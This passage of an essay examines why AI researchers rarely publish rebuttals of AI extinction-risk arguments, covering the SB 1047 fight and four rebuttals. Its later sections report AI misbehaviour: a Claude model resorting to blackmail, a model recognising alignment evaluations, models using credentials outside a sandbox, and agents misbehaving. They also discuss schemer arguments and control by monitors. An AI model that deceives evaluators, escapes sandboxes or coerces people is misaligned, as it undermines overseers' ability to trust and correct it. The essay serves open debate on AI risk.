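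Journalists have found plenty of unhappy researchers at AI companies, so one might expect them to have heard by now if a company had blocked a rebuttal of AI risk arguments. If each blocked rebuttal had a hypothetical 5% chance of reaching a reporter or turning up in a former employee's essay, and the companies had blocked 100 of them, the chance that nobody outside would know of any is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If they had blocked 20, the chance is about 36%. Large-scale suppression is therefore unlikely, but a modest amount could have gone unnoticed, and even 20 careful rebuttals would be a lot compared with what anyone has published.

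Self-censorship is harder to detect than a rejected draft. A researcher who expects trouble and never writes a draft leaves nothing to leak, and may not even think of it as a decision. The interviews and surveys of researchers don't help much, because Gates didn't ask why people hadn't published a rebuttal, and only 16% of Field's respondents worked in industry. One former employee's rejected draft, with the reviewer's comments, would be better evidence about employers than anything now available.

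## California's SB 1047 and the cost of taking a public side

Even a tenured professor who needs nobody's permission to publish takes a reputational risk (*R* in the decision rule) by writing a rebuttal. Colleagues may decide that the professor has joined a political camp, and strangers may look for a financial motive. In 2024, some of the best-known people in AI publicly took opposite sides on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, so it is possible to check what their opponents accused them of and whether their careers suffered.

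### The bill and the two sides

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous abilities and take reasonable precautions. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* explains that a developer would have been liable for damages only if all of these were true:

- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million in damage, for instance through a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a crime that an AI carried out by itself.
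- A search engine or a weaker model could not have done the same harm.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

Both houses of the California Legislature approved the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, calling it too broad, as Fortune (2024) reported.

In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Goldman (2024) names three prominent researchers among the bill's opponents: Andrew Ng, founder of the Google Brain research team; Fei-Fei Li, a computer science professor at Stanford; and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. In a letter to the state's leaders with Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, they called it "remarkably light-touch" and said that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Hinton,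 Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, so a difference in expertise doesn't explain why they disagreed.

A researcher's position on the bill doesn't reliably indicate what they think of the core argument for AI risk. Gary Marcus, who rejected Jacob Coxon's prediction of extinction in 2026, signed the academics' letter in favour of SB 1047. Another researcher could accept all five steps of the core argument and still think Wiener had drafted a bad law.

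### What the opponents argued

If researchers stay silent because they think AI risk arguments are too weak to bother with, we would expect them to speak up when those arguments start to affect laws. SB 1047 was a good occasion to do so. Several of the bill's supporters were worried about extinction, it had passed the state senate by 32 votes to 1, and a short, convincing refutation would have helped anyone trying to stop it.

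The prominent opponents mostly wrote about the bill's side effects. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, argued that developers can't predict every use of their models. She also thought that a compulsory "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on freely available models, and that universities would lose access to models they need for teaching and research. She complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She did not mention extinction or explain why a very capable AI would stay under human control. Ng told Goldman that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this one was not.

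A statement by AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, with students and postdocs from two other universities, came closer to addressing the AI risk arguments. According to CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that opposed the bill, the signatories called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". The objection to forecasting resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about extinction probabilities. It is a reason to distrust forecasts of the danger, but it doesn't identify a faulty step in the argument.

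The lack of refutations counts somewhat against the dismissal explanation. But the opponents had a partial excuse, because most of the harms in the bill were things people would do with AI, which a rebuttal of the core argument wouldn't have addressed. Politicians also tend to care more about start-ups leaving the state than about what a superintelligence would want, so opponents who wanted to win had good reason to write about start-ups.

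Extinction was part of the debate over SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, complained that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks". An expert who could show in two pages that those risks weren't real would have helped her case.

### What each side accused the other of

Li's critics accused her of a conflict of interest. She had founded an AI start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li's article mentioned the company. The author note under her article describes her only as a computer scientist, though Fortune did mention World Labs when it reported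 the veto.

Lovely also called Li's claim about the kill switch false. Marcus was more polite in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He told Li that he respected her work, but that her article didn't match his understanding of the bill and offered too little as an alternative.

Opponents made similar accusations about the bill's supporters. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote "EA [effective altruism] just doing EA things" about a list of organisations backing the bill. Goldman pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who was promoting the bill, directed the Center for AI Safety, and that the center had support from Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism. Hendrycks said in turn that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever was in it.

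The organisers of the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto also published messages from signatories. One accused unnamed "thought leaders" of making a living by inspiring fear. Another wrote that supporters, also unnamed, had set up companies to profit from the bill. LeCun, who signed as a New York University professor without mentioning his job at Meta, attributed many supporters' views to inexperience and naivety.

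Wiener told Goldman that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". Anyone thinking of writing a rebuttal could reasonably have concluded that people on one side or the other would look into their funding, and many machine learning professors have a start-up or a company grant.

Some of this scrutiny is useful. Li's company was a good reason to check her predictions about the bill's effect on small developers, because most readers can't easily judge those themselves. It would be a worse reason to ignore an objection to instrumental convergence, though many readers would probably treat an author's investments much like their employer.

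### Whether anyone's career suffered

Li's opposition doesn't seem to have hurt her. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he proposed that she lead a group of researchers to work out new rules. A later State Senate press release from Wiener's office lists her among the experts in charge of that group. LeCun stayed at Meta for more than a year and then left over other disagreements. Hinton, who supported the bill, won a Nobel Prize nine days after the veto. No researcher seems to have lost a job, a grant or a promotion for taking either side.

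Some people with less security also spoke up. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* describes a letter from 113 current and former staff of AI companies. Thirty-seven of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, all of which opposed the bill. Others signed anonymously, so they presumably expected trouble. (One of the provisions they were supporting would have protected employees who report safety risks, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).)

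Li, Ng, LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Russell were all famous before 2024, and between them they had about as much protection as anyone in the field. A doctoral student who will need a recommendation letter from one of them and a job from a former student of another is in a different position. The open letters provide a little evidence about such people:

| Letter | Signatures | Students | Postdocs |
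|---|---|---|---|
| Academics for the bill | 81 | 37 | 7 |
| Request for a veto | 228 | 8 | 0 |

Junior researchers were evidently willing to join either side. Students and postdocs signed the University of California statement against the bill. Most of the people who asked for a veto were founders, investors and company engineers, so one wouldn't expect many students among them, even if students felt as free to oppose the bill as to support it.

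Signing a letter is much safer than writing a paper, though. A student who is one of 60 signatories shares the blame and can later claim to have agreed only with the general idea, while someone who writes a rebuttal has to defend every sentence. Nobody knows how many students wanted to sign one of these letters but were afraid to.

### The stigma on worrying about extinction

For much of the past fifteen years, researchers who worried about AI risked their reputations more than those who didn't. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, blames the field's history of repeatedly promising human-level intelligence and failing to deliver it. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and worked on narrower problems such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the danger again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their worries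 science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune as saying it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried".

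A taboo like this could also discourage rebuttals, because spending two months refuting an argument implies that it deserves that much attention. An astronomer who published a detailed refutation of astrology might seem odd to colleagues for the same reason. But sceptics clearly risked less than believers. Ng compared fear of dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and there is no sign that this harmed him. The taboo therefore helps explain why sceptics dismissed the subject in a sentence, but it doesn't explain as well why almost none of them gave their reasons.

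Krueger's memories of individual conversations suggest another explanation. In *Diary of a Doomer* he recalls that open mockery gave way to polite respect around 2016, the year of the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference. Strangers at conferences would ask what he worked on, and he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own research. When he asked if they were worried, they said not really, because they mostly thought about their own area.

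These people sound uninterested, not afraid for their careers. In the decision rule, that means a low *V*, the value of settling the question. Krueger also recalls that researchers in his part of the field dismissed Russell as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had replaced, and Bostrom as a philosopher. Neither reaction has much to do with professional risk, but both would have kept researchers from reading the arguments, which fits the unfamiliarity explanation.

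Krueger has a stake in this debate. He initiated the 2023 extinction statement and now runs Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, according to the biography accompanying *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026). His own career suggests that researchers could break the taboo and still succeed, since he talked about extinction "every chance I get" and became a professor. But his case may not be typical, because researchers who spoke up and then failed to find a job are less likely to be invited to address a parliament.

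### Health researchers attacked in Congress

Nobody has measured how political attacks affect what AI researchers write, but the sociologist Joanna Kempner has measured the effect on health researchers. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four were for studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October a congressional aide sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed and defended all the grants, and nobody lost funding.

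For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers whose grants had come under attack. She then sent a survey to all 162 of them, and 82 replied in 2006.

| What they did because of the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed sensitive words from grant applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less controversial | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
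| Changed jobs or left research | 5% (4 people) |

Some of the rewording was superficial, as when one respondent replaced "sex workers" with "women at risk". Other changes affected the science. One researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead. The attack made about 10% of respondents more committed to their work, though even they censored themselves in some ways.

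These results are relevant to AI because the researchers suffered no formal punishment. A public attack alone led about 14 of the 82 who replied to abandon work. People who had dropped studies may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the 80 who didn't reply had dropped any, the share would still be about 9%.

An effect of this size would be far too small to explain the shortage of rebuttals. The shares for reframing and dropping studies add up to 24%. In the earlier example, 10,000 sceptical researchers would be expected to write ten rebuttals. If political risk made 24% of those authors give up, seven or eight rebuttals would still be written.

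The effect on rebuttals could be larger, because rebuttals are easier to abandon. Most of the researchers Kempner studied depended on NIH grants for the kind of large study they wanted to do, and all but eight had already applied for another. A machine learning researcher can drop a rebuttal without affecting the rest of their work. The effect could also be smaller, because members of Congress had singled out some of Kempner's researchers by name, and few AI sceptics have experienced anything similar.

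The most common response is to change the wording, which suggests also looking for papers that address AI risk arguments indirectly. A researcher who doubts that AI systems would resist shutdown could publish experiments on how language models follow instructions, and never mention extinction. The paper would not be a rebuttal, because it wouldn't state the argument it undermines, and a search of titles would miss it. Some of the evidence that sceptics rely on may already have been published this way.

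Kempner acknowledges that the study can't prove that the controversy caused the changes, because people were recalling decisions from up to three years earlier and there was no comparison group. The sample could also be biased in either direction, since three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about taking part. Everyone in the sample had already won a major grant. Kempner found no clear difference between researchers with and without tenure, but the sample was too small to rule one out, and the study provides no information about students.

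### The politics of 2026

In 2018, an objection to instrumental convergence would have been useless to almost any politician, but by 2024 that had changed. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) reported that they and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, sided with Li. According to Lovely, Pelosi's statement and the congressional letter both cited Li's article prominently. Li had written about policy and wanted to influence it, but a researcher whose technical paper happened to suit one side would have had no more control than Li over who quoted it.

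Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how Coxon's resignation in September brought a once esoteric debate over the probability of doom to lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. Groups on both sides then campaigned in the November midterms, including Leading the Future, a fund that OpenAI's president helps finance. According to an analysis in Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly, those campaigning for safety did well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI seemed to have decided few races.

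On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, publicly argued for keeping people in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and Axios stood by its report.

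That dispute is about whether people should give up control on purpose, while the core argument is about machines that take control against people's wishes. A paper showing that no AI would ever resist being switched off would not settle whether anyone ought to put one in charge of a government. But someone who had followed that week's news could easily take the paper as support for handing over power, since it would make doing so look safer.

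This political situation makes readers more likely to see a technical rebuttal as political. Its conclusion would suit companies that want fewer rules and be awkward for politicians who have just won elections while promising more, and journalists would probably ask who had paid for it. The situation also gives researchers a stronger reason to write a rebuttal, because a flaw in the risk argument now matters to people who are drafting laws. In the decision rule, both *V* and *R* have gone up, and it isn't clear which has gone up more.

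Authors can reduce the risk to their reputations. Marcus's support for SB 1047 makes it hard to accuse him of dismissing the danger of extinction to protect the industry from regulation. A sceptic who favours safety testing for other reasons, such as the risk of biological weapons, could say so on the first page of a rebuttal. This might persuade more people to read the argument, though it wouldn't improve it.

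## Computer scientists who wrote rebuttals anyway

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is one of at least four substantial answers to AI risk arguments that people in the field published between 2023 and 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people who doubt AI will cause a catastrophe came together as a camp only in 2024, largely during the debate over SB 1047. So the political fight gave some researchers a reason to write, even if it discouraged others.

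The four texts have eleven authors in total. Each text addresses a different part of the case for AI risk, and some answer it much more directly than others.

### Whether an AI could do without people

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They grant for the sake of argument that AI will become better than people at almost any mental task, and then ask how it would kill everyone.

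They write that species have driven others to extinction by competing for their resources, hunting them, or changing their environment. They don't think AI could do any of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, so it would benefit from getting rid of them only if machines had already taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation. It can't hunt people unless somebody gives it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. Each of these is a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger and stop. In the meantime, a superintelligence would presumably notice that it needs people, much as people need plants for oxygen, and try to preserve them.

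This is a developed version of an objection that Swoboda and colleagues found in the press, that people will have many chances to intervene. Their reply, that a superintelligence could by definition get round such obstacles, applies here too, with the same weakness. A better reply is that a machine's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts. Companies have commercial reasons to automate each link in the supply chain, so the chances to intervene could pass without anybody treating them as such. The machine would also have good reason to behave well while it still needed people. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might talk people into building what it needs. Their answer is to train people to resist manipulation, as companies train staff to spot phishing emails, which seems a weak defence against the superintelligence they have just granted.

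They also argue at length against the idea that smarter species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They point out that plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, when three quarters of all species disappeared. This is a good reply to a weak argument, but the core argument for AI risk relies on instrumental convergence, not on any claim about biology. If the unfamiliarity explanation is right, we should expect this kind of mismatch between the rebuttals and the core argument.

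### Counting possible goals

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the much narrower claim that training will produce schemers, AIs that only pretend to share people's aims. Joseph Carlsmith had written a long report on this possibility, and one of his main reasons for worry was a counting argument. According to this argument, a great many goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training and pursue something else later, but only a few would make it behave well because it wanted to, so training will probably produce a schemer.

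Belrose and Pope reply with a parody in which the same counting logic would wrongly imply that neural networks can't learn to add. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so practically every function that gets the 992 training problems right gets most of the others wrong. If counting functions were a good guide, the network would memorise its examples and fail on new problems.

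Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. They scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would get 50%, while a normally trained network scored 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good one in their internal settings, yet ordinary training didn't produce them. Training evidently isn't a random choice among all the networks that fit the examples.

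Belrose and Pope argue that the underlying mistake is to assume that all possibilities are equally likely when nobody knows better. The answer then depends on how one divides them up. If the only two possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, everything has a 50% chance. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

The best reply came in the comments on LessWrong, where Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes defended a corrected version of the argument. They say one should count networks instead of functions or goals, because many different networks can carry out the same simple function. For example, if a network consists of 10 on-off switches, there are 1,024 possible networks. A simple goal that fixes 3 of the switches leaves 7 free, so 128 networks have it, while only 4 networks have a complicated goal that fixes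 8. The simple goal is therefore 32 times as likely as any particular complicated one, but 33 such complicated goals together would be more likely than the simple one.

This explains why networks learn to add, since addition is a simple rule. It also shows why the parody doesn't settle whether schemers are likely. That depends on how simple the wanted goal is and how many unwanted ones there are, and Byrnes thinks helpfulness takes more specifying than "any goal at all". Every goal also fits the training data if the AI is clever enough to fake good behaviour, whereas not every way of adding numbers fits the training data for addition.

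Belrose and Pope refuted the counting argument on its own, which some people had been relying on. Their 0.1% estimate needs a further argument about the kinds of network that training favours, which they only sketched and promised to develop in a later post. One LessWrong reader gave the essay a "very grudging +9" for its central point, then cut the score to +1 after reading Byrnes. The dispute continued in May 2026 with the post *Counting arguments in AI safety*.

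### Keeping power away from capable machines

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. On the danger of losing control, they distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has to change the world. They argue that a very capable system becomes dangerous only if it acquires power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume it would acquire power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from acquiring that power.

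They propose to do this with methods engineers already use. A system should have access only to what it needs for its task. Monitors can watch for odd behaviour, circuit breakers can halt a system that crosses a limit, and simpler, more reliable AI can supervise more capable AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the first step of the core argument, that a machine might take its instructions disastrously literally. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Organisations give a system serious responsibilities only after it has done well with minor ones, so one that lacked common sense would never be trusted with anything important. An AI that behaved well on purpose until it was powerful would pass those early tests. They call such deception a "mere engineering problem", though an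 important one, and point out that an AI's developers can look inside it and use other AI to catch it.

They aimed to state a worldview and do not claim to have written a full rebuttal. They say that a point-by-point response to possible objections would have made the paper several times longer. The two were willing to write a very long essay, but a full rebuttal would have taken still more time away from other work.

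Somebody else did go point by point. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues quote the essay at length and contest six of its claims. Three of their objections bear directly on loss of control:

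- The average hospital or company may adopt AI slowly, but the AI companies themselves adopt it at once, and they are the ones who could use it to build better AI.
- There is no reason to think that the best human performance is close to the best possible. Someone who noticed that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour wouldn't conclude that this was the speed of light.
- Ordinary security works against ordinary criminals. Against an opponent as able as Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, a good password is useless. Spy agencies therefore also check whether their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of giving an AI the right goals.

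Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, respond that Alexander mostly does not address their argument. They say they were comparing AI with people who use AI, so better AI improves both sides. This avoids the point about runners, but in chess, as they acknowledge in their own essay, the human half of such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If other subjects went the same way, it would be hard to say how the human was still in control.

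They declined to answer Alexander in detail, saying they preferred moderated conversations to "Substack rebuttals and counter-rebuttals". They had taken part in eight to ten such conversations over the previous year. So some of the answers that seem to be missing were given in conversation, and a search for papers won't find them. But spoken arguments can be incomplete. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that 76% of the guests' conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

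The disagreement about adoption is the easiest to make progress on, because Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of their position. In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to slowly adopt AI before causing harm. They meant human attackers, but an AI that tried to escape its developer wouldn't have to wait for adoption either, so slow adoption offers little protection against the danger in the core argument. Their argument about that danger therefore depends almost entirely on whether monitoring and restricted access would work.

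### A start-up's answer to its critics

The most hostile of the four is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, in which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They chose the book because they thought it came closest to a standard statement of the case for AI risk. The three had founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating human labour, and they begin by mentioning that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

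Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange motives that only look friendly, just as evolution selected for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison with evolution, as Pope did in his prize-winning essay. They argue that evolution can change only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like teaching a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too.

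They also examine the book's evidence of "alien" drives, such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a version of Grok that called itself MechaHitler, and point out that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings. They object that any friendly behaviour can be explained away as pretence. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

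The cookie example is persuasive about today's chatbots. The argument about human failings is weaker, because almost anything a machine learns from human writing will resemble something humans do, and it is hard to see what behaviour Barnett and colleagues would accept as alien. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that fits every observation, but their own theory comes fairly close to doing the same. Some readers also replied that a machine needn't have alien motives to be dangerous, since a person with ordinary selfish motives and far more power than everyone else would be dangerous too.

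Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get only one try, because the first AI able to kill everyone must not want to. Barnett and colleagues' last argument is that there are many stages between a harmless machine and an all-powerful one. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody can easily switch it off but it can't take over the world. They say AI will also pass through these middle stages, and people will find and fix problems along the way, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

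This is a good reason to expect many warnings. It doesn't fully answer the book's claim that, however much practice comes beforehand, the methods must still work the first time failure would be fatal. The question is how much the earlier problems resemble the later ones, and neither side has much evidence about that. At least one critic answered the essay line by line. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces the essay on LessWrong with a reader's objections inserted into the text.

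### The authors and what they gained

None of the four appeared at a machine learning conference or in a machine learning journal.

| Rebuttal | Authors' positions | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Three Montreal academics and a Google vice president | *Noema*, a magazine |
| Belrose and Pope | Two machine learning researchers, one of them a doctoral student a few months earlier | A blog, LessWrong and the EA Forum |
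| Narayanan and Kapoor | A Princeton professor and a doctoral student | A research institute's website |
| Barnett and colleagues | Three founders of an AI start-up | Their company's website |

Researchers don't seem to have needed tenure to write a rebuttal. Dhanya Sridhar, one of the *Noema* authors, was an assistant professor, and Kapoor and Pope had not yet had their first academic jobs. The Montreal academics also belonged to Mila, the AI institute Yoshua Bengio founded, and Bengio had signed the statement they were criticising. Contradicting him doesn't appear to have harmed anyone. By 2025 the note under their essay still listed all the Montreal academics in university posts, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas was leading a research team at Google.

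All the junior authors had co-authors. A doctoral student whose supervisor wants to write the same essay takes much less risk than one whose supervisor will ask them to justify spending two months on it.

Two of the texts have authors with an obvious commercial interest. Mechanize's founders were defending their own business, so the value to them of settling the question (*V* in the decision rule) included gaining customers and recruits. They also had no employer to overrule them. Agüera y Arcas worked for a company that sells AI.

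Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest case of public attention replacing venue credit. They already had an audience from their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and a newsletter that, according to its *About* page, over 60,000 people read. Even so, *AI as Normal Technology* became, in their words, "the most influential thing either of us had ever done". Three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* discussed the essay in depth in a single month. Narayanan presented it at a World Bank conference, and the two renamed their newsletter after it and began expanding it into a book for publication in 2027. They credit part of this to luck, since the essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027* and journalists could contrast the two.

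*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes the invited keynote on the framework that Narayanan gave at ICML in July 2026. The conference's 2025 position papers had included no rebuttals. An invitation to address the whole conference is probably worth more to a career than a position paper, but this one came more than a year after the essay, and no doctoral student could have planned on it.

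It also isn't clear that the rebuttal attracted the attention. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many readers find their framework useful for thinking about the economy but are unconvinced by what it implies about safety. One of them is the journalist Derek Thompson, who treated their essay as one side of the whole debate in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI would change jobs slowly but thought its risks might justify extraordinary government action. A researcher who published only the part about losing control of AI might have had far fewer readers.

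Narayanan and Kapoor met fairly mild hostility. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Watters (2026) attacked the phrase from the opposite side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, part of a university lecture series critical of AI in education. Alexander, by contrast, praised Narayanan and Kapoor's willingness to cooperate, and the pair were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team.

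All of this evidence comes from people whose incentives didn't stop them from writing. It shows that somebody with a secure post, a company or a ready-made audience can publish a rebuttal and do well out of it, but not what would have happened to a doctoral student with none of these. Kapoor is the nearest thing to such a student, and he worked at a policy centre where essays on AI and society are part of the job, so the essay took much less time away from his research than it would have for somebody who designs neural networks. Researchers who started a rebuttal and gave up would tell us most about incentives, but almost by definition they have published nothing about it.

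### How quickly a rebuttal goes out of date

Another drawback of writing a rebuttal is that it may not stay right for long. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists about extinction and found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and much less about values. A forecast can fail within a year or two, while a claim about causes usually lasts longer unless it includes an implicit forecast.

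Recent results have already weakened some of the forecasts. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that robotics was not advancing nearly as fast as AI and was unlikely to. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that a general-purpose language model controlling a simulated humanoid succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. An economy that runs without people is still a long way off, so their central point that AI depends on people for now still holds, but their reassurance about how long that dependence will last is weaker.

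Their checkpoints have held up better than one might expect. In the November 2026 elections, American voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. They were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, but the votes show that people can still refuse to build what AI needs.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and seemed modest. By July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner had reported moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as good as professional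 canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This weakens the prediction but doesn't quite refute it, because the original essay had ruled out charitable giving as a test on the grounds that people often give willingly.

The claim about slow adoption doesn't depend on either of these, and it looks fairly sound. Better models haven't changed adoption very much. According to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026, only a quarter of American businesses use AI, and Gallup found that 16% of employees use it daily.

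Self-improvement is a bigger problem for them. In the 2025 essay they claimed that their argument for slow impacts would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. That September they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself recursively, though they thought researchers were nowhere close. In his ICML keynote, Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" something like that causes a break with the past. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But "nowhere close" is no longer a safe description, because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research.

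Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the worry about literal-minded machines implicitly assumes that a system's behavior in minor jobs predicts its behavior in major ones. That assumption is harder to rely on if the system can tell when people are testing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Noticing a test doesn't necessarily mean behaving differently in it, but their "engineering problem" has become harder since they wrote.

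The same model gives some support to Barnett and colleagues, who said to expect improvement between versions. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. Its output also mentioned the possibility of a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests. Their remark that people rarely if ever catch AI plotting to kill everyone is still true, though OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 2026.

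Progress in AI has probably weakened Belrose and Pope's rebuttal the least. They doubted that training would favour schemers, partly because, as they briefly argued, long chains of if-then reasoning are hard for the shallow networks that make up a deep one. Developers have since built models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the depth of the network is much less of a limit. Their main argument, that one can't get probabilities by counting possibilities, doesn't depend on what AI can do, so it will be as good in ten years as it was in 2024. The same is true of the philosophers' objections to instrumental convergence.

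A rebuttal is likely to become outdated sooner if it relies on more premises about what AI can't do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each premise has a 25% chance per year of becoming false as AI improves, independently of the others. A rebuttal that needs one such premise then has a 56% chance of surviving two years, while one that needs four has about a 10% chance (0.75⁸).

The delay before publication further discourages rebuttals. Authors submit position papers to ICML in January and present them in July, while a blog post can be published the day it is finished. The wait most weakens rebuttals based on what current systems do, which are the ones machine learning researchers are best placed to write.
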